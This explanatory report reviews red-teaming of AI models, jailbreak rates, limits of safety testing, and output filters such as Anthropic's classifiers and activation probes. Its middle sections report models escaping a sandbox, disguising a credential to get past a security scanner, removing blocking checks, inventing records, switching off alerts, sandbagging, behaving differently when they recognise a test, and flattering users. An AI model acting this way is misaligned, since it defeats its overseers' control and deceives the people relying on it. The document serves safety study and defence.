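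The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a jailbreak of Fable 5 a month earlier. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Amazon reportedly discovered a jailbreak that allowed searches for software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government banned non-citizens from using the model. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on July 1, after developing a system to detect and block such attempts. FAR.AI's results date from the week of July 13, so they presumably describe the repaired version. Anthropic also called the jailbreak "narrow", and it may not have met FAR.AI's definition of universal.

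The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later published a result closer to AISI's. Its investigators secretly tested the versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that consumers were using in spring 2026. All four at first refused to help plan an attack. Each then produced a viable plan in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. The investigators tried only one scenario on each model, so they did not show that any jailbreak was universal. But they had no commercial interest in the outcome, and they tested the same products the public uses.

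AISI's more recent tests do not settle whether every system still breaks, because AISI ran them with safeguards disabled. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, had completed unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects in 29.2% of runs (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). In December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, also without safeguards, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). These results show how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, but not how long an expert would need to get past them.

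### How the test can change the ranking

In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one message and the tester grades the reply, while in a multi-turn test the attacker can continue the conversation after a refusal. Cisco ran both on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using about 30,000 single-turn prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Different models came first in the two tests, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

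| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | Low single digits | 11–16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

A company choosing by the single-turn results would have picked a Claude model, but one choosing by the multi-turn results would have picked Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had looked fairly weak in the single-turn test. More than half of the models had a gap of at least 15 percentage points between the two tests.

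The ranking of the top models is less certain than the size of these gaps. Each model faced fewer than 500 multi-turn attacks on average, spread over roughly 95 conversations. Nova 2 Lite's lead of about 3 points over the best Claude model could easily be chance, but Gemini 3 Pro's jump from 18% to 73% is too large to be chance.

Results also depend on a model's settings. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst multi-turn result, 88%, when it answered without reasoning first. Turning reasoning on cut the rate roughly in half, so a published score for the model would mean little to a buyer who did not know which setting the testers had used.

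Cisco sells security products to companies that use AI, so it benefits from a finding that the models are unsafe by themselves. Amy Chang, who heads its AI threat research, says extra guardrails reduce the risk without removing it. The changes in ranking are harder to attribute to Cisco's commercial interest, since it has no obvious reason to prefer Amazon's model to Anthropic's.

### Newer models and open weights

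In early December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker listed lower figures for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra gave forbidden help on 1.4% of attempts in the chemical weapons test and 2.9% in the biological one. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public contest that ended on November 27, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

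These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because getting one forbidden answer is a much smaller success than finding an attack that works on three-quarters of requests. They are also rates for a single attempt, and at 1.4% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure, which suggests that persistence helps.

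Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 safety benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model did worst of the 24 in the November contest, so the partnership does not seem to have led to a favorable result for Nvidia.

Scale found a larger difference between open and closed models in a September 2026 comparison. Oathout and colleagues report that the company put 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse to six models and had another language model grade the answers. An open-weight model gave usable offensive help on 44% of them. Every leading closed model was below 16%, and the two best were below 1%. The test was single-turn, and Cisco's results suggest that the closed models' rates might be higher in a longer conversation. The open-weight figure may also be too low, because a user can remove the model's refusal training.

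Oathout and colleagues conclude that a closed model protects no one by refusing to explain a port scanner, because the attacker will use a more permissive model. They are right about port scanners, which are common tools. For more dangerous help, FAR.AI argues that if attackers can switch models, the weakest widely available model determines how safe everyone is, so every developer should meet a minimum standard. Even if some developers never do, AISI sees value in strong safeguards on the most capable models. These models are usually ahead of the weakly protected ones, so safeguarding them delays the point at which attackers can easily get a new capability and gives defenders time to prepare.

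### Where red-teaming works best

Red-teaming is most informative about harms that somebody has already thought of. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. It also said that spotting failures no previous model has shown is an open technical problem.

For known harms, running the same attacks on an old and a new version of a model can also show whether and where the new one has improved. Timm and colleagues ran the same tests on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. Neither an overall score nor a biology test alone would have shown this difference between domains.

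Developers use such comparisons to catch safeguards that have weakened. During testing, OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted what the models would refuse, according to a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI releases, thinks this only partly solved the problem.

Retesting can show that a repair worked, at least on the requests tested, as SecureBio's second test of GPT-6.2 Astra did. But the repair may not last, because developers keep adjusting models and safeguards after release. SecureBio now repeats a test of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers, and *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers October 6 to November 5, 2026. Most models' scores hardly changed, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from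 about 37% to 57% in early November, which made the model more useful. Anyone relying on tests from the day of release could just as easily miss a similar change in its answers to dangerous questions.

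## Why can a model pass red-teaming and still fail in use?

A model can pass because the test was too small. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. A model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

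In 100 million similar requests, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero, but the developer can't tell from the test. To lower the limit to one failure in 100 million requests, the developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

Even the limit of 30,000 holds only if the trials are independent. If the developer wrote 100 basic questions and reworded each one 100 times, versions of the same question will tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only 100 trials, and the limit on the failure rate rises to about 3%.

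The limit also applies only to the kind of request that the developer sampled. Suppose 1% of real requests mix two languages, the model fails on a tenth of those, and the test included none of them. The model would then fail 100,000 times in 100 million requests, more than three times the supposed maximum, and a bigger test of the same kind would not reveal any of these failures. Red-team prompts differ from ordinary requests because the team writes them to cause failures, so a red team's success rate can't be converted directly into a failure rate for ordinary use.

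### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from a test that found no dangerous answers. A model's answers to the same request vary between attempts, so a request it refuses in testing might still get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call the chance of a dangerous answer the request's elicitation probability.

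As with repeated jailbreak attempts, these small chances add up, so 10,000 requests that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. Some requests are much riskier than others, and much of the danger comes from the worst few. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. They find that −log Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n, as the statistics of extreme values gave them reason to expect. They measure the elicitation probability of every request in a small test, fit this pattern to the ten highest, and extrapolate to larger numbers of requests.

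Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in 100 million attempts (10⁻⁸), and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 will succeed once in 100 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 once in ten. A developer who tried each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

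To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 requests and compared them with results from up to 90,000. Overall, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, this rose to 86%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 counts as accurate if the true figure is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. But the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

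Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The forecasts address the size of a test but not its other weaknesses. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, but acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, while commercial models handle billions of requests a day. The developer must also name the behaviour in advance to measure its probability.

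### A harm nobody tested for

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

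The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and a flattering model can pass such tests as easily as a blunt one. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so it may not have red-teamed this update. Red-teamers checking whether the model would help with weapons would probably have missed the sycophancy anyway.

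Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version, and those users seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test based on user approval is a particularly poor check for sycophancy, because flattery may improve the result.

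The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let problems with personality or honesty block a release even when the metrics look good. The new test should help prevent a repeat of this failure, but not failures that nobody has thought to measure. The second promise may matter more, because it gives weight to testers who notice a problem they cannot yet quantify.

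### Failures that take hours to appear

Some failures appear only when a model works for a long time, partly because small risks add up over many steps. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, this will happen in about 0.1% of ten-step tests but almost 10% of 1,000-step tasks. An agent that keeps trying may also find opportunities that don't arise in a short test.

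OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests missed in an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It had been instructed to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's rules called for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up, but the new model might have looked just as safe as they did in a half-hour test.

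In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner, and openly wrote that this was the purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result, so a test or safeguard that judges one action at a time can miss it.

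OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When the company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI rated all the missed actions low in severity.

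This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with such incidents in mind. At least one miss also seems to have been minor only by luck. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out first. OpenAI has since restored limited access and reports that this model has not seriously circumvented the safeguards, although other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the report.

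### Models that recognise a test

A long and varied test may still mislead if the model can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. The cues include invented data, inconsistent responses from software tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that models get better at noticing these cues with each generation, so a newer model may detect a test that an earlier one did not.

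System cards from 2026 support this. In May, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 described "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness, with only modest effects on behaviour. In June, its card for Mythos 5 called the rates of evaluation awareness significant. By November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 as 36%, 35% and 32%. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin,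 2026).

Counting how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor by this measure. But according to a passage from Anthropic's card in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from a method that examines the model's internal states, so it can include unspoken awareness. But cheema complains that Anthropic does not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot adjust the test results to account for the awareness.

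A small experiment on Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), also on LessWrong, describes a test in which models were given a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the author added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task that had real flaws rather than a deliberate trap. A developer who tested only with obvious traps could therefore have concluded that the new model was much more honest than it was.

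OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction, with models doing worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models, acting as agents, respected warnings in a test and in similar real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six showed the gap, which ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

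The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as one of them. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Announcing a test made no significant difference, but stating the right purpose raised success substantially and stating the wrong one lowered it. They caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones and that six models are a small sample.

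Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

### Hiding an ability

A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on capability tests, could get weaker safeguards than its real abilities call for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, mostly from AISI with others from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether experts could detect sandbagging.

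A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a secret trigger, and left the other three able to do their best. One of these two, Cedar, imitated the mistakes of a real, weaker model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract false suspicion.

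A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours looking for signs of deception by reading transcripts, questioning the models and using activation probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. It was suspicious of all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release.

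In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, which exposed it as a sandbagger. But the team also withdrew its correct suspicion of Oak, because it had run out of time to repeat this training with the hacking challenges. It ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that training on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

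Detecting whether a model is hiding an ability matters less to a developer who only wants to know what the model can do, since training can reveal the ability either way. Detection still matters because, as AISI points out in its summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a model that hides one ability may be deceptive in other ways. AISI also notes that outside testers often lack the access needed for training, and that many open-ended tasks have no perfect answer to train on.

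The game does not show that any commercial model sandbags. The red team directly trained its models to sandbag, as a malicious developer might. A model that developed the behaviour without such training would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which might make it easier to catch, but it might also adapt to attempts to bring out its abilities. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, and Taylor and colleagues say the experiment is too small to give reliable detection rates.

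### When a harmful answer is not much help

Red-teaming can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A forbidden answer shows that the safeguards failed, but the information may be wrong, easy to find elsewhere, or useless to someone without laboratory skills. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) objects that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the result with what people could do using ordinary tools such as a search engine.

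One proposed measure, harmful capability uplift, compares how well people perform a harmful task with and without AI. An experiment would test people working without AI, the AI working alone, and people working with it. The uplift ratio is U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it). If 40% of participants complete a task with the model and 8% without it, U is 5. If 38% can do it without the model, U is only about 1.05, even if the model gives the same answers in both cases. The AI-only results show whether people add anything to the model's solution or merely pass it on.

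If some people succeed with the model but nobody does without it, the ratio U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. U can mislead when success rates are low, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives the same value as a rise from 10% to 50%. Anyone using it to make decisions would also need the underlying rates.

Such experiments are difficult to run. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use safer tasks, and performance on those may not predict performance on dangerous ones. The experiments also need many participants, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues say that existing studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have used samples that were too small, lacked control groups or used inconsistent methods.

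Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, used estimates of how much time the model saved. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. These are guesses about what people could have done alone, so they are weaker evidence than results from a control group. No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that saving a lot of time did not produce a workable plan.

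Uplift experiments might also reveal a danger that red-team graders can miss, the harmful project split into innocent-looking requests.

### Learning from real use

Developers can continue testing after release. OpenAI's approach is to start with limited access, monitor use, and keep the ability to pause or reverse the release. This provides a larger and more realistic sample than red-teaming alone. If a limited release produces a million requests and no failures, the rule of three lowers the upper limit on failures in 100 million similar requests from 30,000 to 300. But this limit holds only if the first users resemble the later ones and the developer would notice a failure.

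The GPT-4o update shows how the second condition can fail. OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, but mainly learned that they liked it. The limited release of the long-running model worked better because the company was monitoring what the model did. Even then, OpenAI could not undo everything. It quickly closed the unauthorised submission on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This did no obvious harm, but private data would have been just as hard to take back.

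Monitoring can also find failures that nobody wrote a test for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. In the audits, AI agents with a large amount of computing power search for failures. These agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and invented records without telling the user, according to Infobae. But an agent can interfere with monitoring. One OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them.

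Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts for monitoring as well. A developer could track the highest elicitation probabilities in current traffic and estimate how long the model could keep running at low risk. Updating the forecast regularly would make it depend less on the assumption that new requests resemble old ones, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

Developers can also build tests from real traffic, for example by replaying anonymised conversations with a new model before its release. This gives a more realistic mixture of requests. However, developers still have to simulate the responses of any software tools, and a model may notice inconsistencies in them. Old conversations also cannot show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. Still, OpenAI found that when its long-running model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved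 more safely in later use. This is stronger evidence for a test than realism alone, because it shows that the score predicts behaviour in use.

Most of this evidence comes from the developers. In November 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, agreed to a six-week pilot in which its staff would work inside OpenAI and review the company's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the staff will examine how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Transluce plans to share its conclusions with OpenAI and the public.

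## How do output filters work, and what do they stop?

An output filter lets a developer deal with dangerous answers without retraining the model. The developer can add one to a finished model, tighten it after an incident, or replace it. Most current filters are themselves language models.

### From a written policy to a blocked answer

The developer first has to write down what the filter should stop. Anthropic calls this policy a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for chemical weapons that forbids, for example, help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The policy has to list permitted subjects too, because a classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

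The developer then needs examples of harmful and harmless text. People can label real conversations, but Anthropic mainly used synthetic examples. A model without refusal training wrote requests in every category of the constitution, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic translated and reworded these automatically and added attacks in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trained a language model on the results to score how likely new text is to be harmful. If the policy changes, the company can generate new examples from the new wording.

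When a score passes the threshold, the system can block the answer, send the exchange to a slower but more accurate check, or just record it. Recording does not stop the first harmful answer, but it can reveal a user who keeps setting off the filter. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of this research, suggests investigating such users and updating the filter if they have found a weakness.

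Filters also differ in which text they check. A filter that checks only the request can act before the model writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer will be. One that checks only the answer may lack the context to classify it, since "Mix them in equal parts and leave overnight" could be about bread dough or something dangerous. A filter that checks the request and answer together can tell these apart, but it has more text to process.

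### Choosing the threshold

The developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch more attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team made this decision for a filter that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to flagging an ordinary request, 5 to missing an attack, and 2 to flagging a harmless security question that resembles an attack, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error. Because real attacks are very rare, they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic, but they were willing to occasionally refuse a security student's harmless question.

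The following table applies the first two weights to a hypothetical filter. At a threshold of 0.5, the weighted error is (50 × 1% + 5 × 10%) / 55, or about 1.8%.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Ordinary requests flagged | Error with weights of 50 and 5 | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 15.1% |

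The best threshold is 0.5 with Google's weights and 0.3 with equal weights, although at 0.3 the filter would block one in 20 ordinary requests.

Anthropic used limits instead of weights to choose its filter's thresholds. Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed ceilings. In longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the filter could add no more than half a percentage point to the false positive rate.

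### Checking an answer while the model writes it

A filter that waits for a finished answer must either delay it or let the user read it unchecked. Anthropic's 2025 filter avoids this by scoring the answer after every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. Each score predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

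In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose checking after each sentence rather than each token, arguing that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable judgement. The user sees a sentence only after the filter has approved it, and the model writes the next sentence during the check. In their simulation, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel would add only 36, as long as the model takes longer to write a sentence than the filter takes to check one.

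The more often a filter checks an answer, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If a filter has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer at each of 16 independent checks, it will stop about 8% of harmless answers. Real checks on the same answer are not independent, but filters designed for finished text can do very badly on partial text. On a test set that Yu and colleagues built, Meta's Llama Guard 3 was good at classifying finished answers, yet it flagged 59.4% of safe answers at some point while they were being written. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard designed for finished answers flagged 45.4%, and the streaming version flagged 12.6%.

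Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. That false positive rate would be far too high for a commercial chatbot. It should be lower on ordinary traffic, because the test sets contain many borderline cases, but Yu and colleagues did not measure this.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The company tested two versions of the system, and the best-known results come from both.

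Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them were active. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, participants submitted 113 reports, of which nine succeeded on more than six questions and none succeeded on all ten.

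But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Refusing so many requests makes attacks much easier to stop, and would make the filter impossible for any company to sell.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, initially for chemical weapons alone, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the filter and 4.4% succeeded with it. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The filter increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, so covering more subjects seems to have made false positives more common.

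Human attackers tested the practical version in a public demonstration in February 2025, trying to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. A total of 339 people used a jailbreak to get at least one question answered. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that produced detailed answers to every question. An automatic grader told the attackers whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a criminal would lack. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have responded to what the attackers found.

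Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part of the system contributed by replaying a sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teaming against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary refusal training. A request classifier reduced this to 2%, and an answer classifier reduced it further, to 0.5%. The rates were low even without safeguards because attackers had often changed the meaning of their questions so much that the answers were no longer useful to them.

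A filter also depends on the software that carries out its decisions. One report to the prototype's bounty programme at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterward.

### Reading the request and answer together

Later tests at Anthropic found attacks that worked because one classifier checked only the request and another checked only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the request while the model is still writing.

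A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is slightly less than half the rate per query. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model had to check every answer.

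The next version used two stages to reduce computation. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not affect the user, because the small classifier only escalates exchanges and does not refuse them. Developers can therefore set its threshold low enough to catch nearly everything suspicious.

The production version replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. Anthropic ran this version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of testing and about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, defined here as an attack that succeeded on all eight questions.

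| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real traffic flagged | Computing cost relative to separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

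The clearest improvement is that the new filter needs less computing. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filter. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates come from different tests. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it flagged 0.073% of traffic, and measured against that rate the drop is about a third. The production version also flagged slightly more traffic than the two intermediate versions.

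### Probes as filters

As a language model processes each token, it produces thousands of numbers that it normally uses once and discards. An activation probe turns these into a score. In its simplest form, the calculation is

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of the model's internal numbers at one token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight from w, learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results and a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the model has already computed x, the probe needs little extra computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

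A score from a single token is unreliable, so the filter averages the totals over 16 tokens during training. Suppose one harmless token produces a total of 3, which σ converts to a 95% probability of harm, while the 15 tokens before it each produce −2. The average is about −1.7, which σ converts to a probability of 16%. Several suspicious tokens in a row would still produce a high score. In use, the filter keeps a running average instead, which takes less memory.

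Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. The probe can then give the opening a low score with little penalty, but it is penalized heavily for any confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

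In a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red-teaming, the probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, perhaps because the probe uses different information. For escalated exchanges, the production system therefore combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

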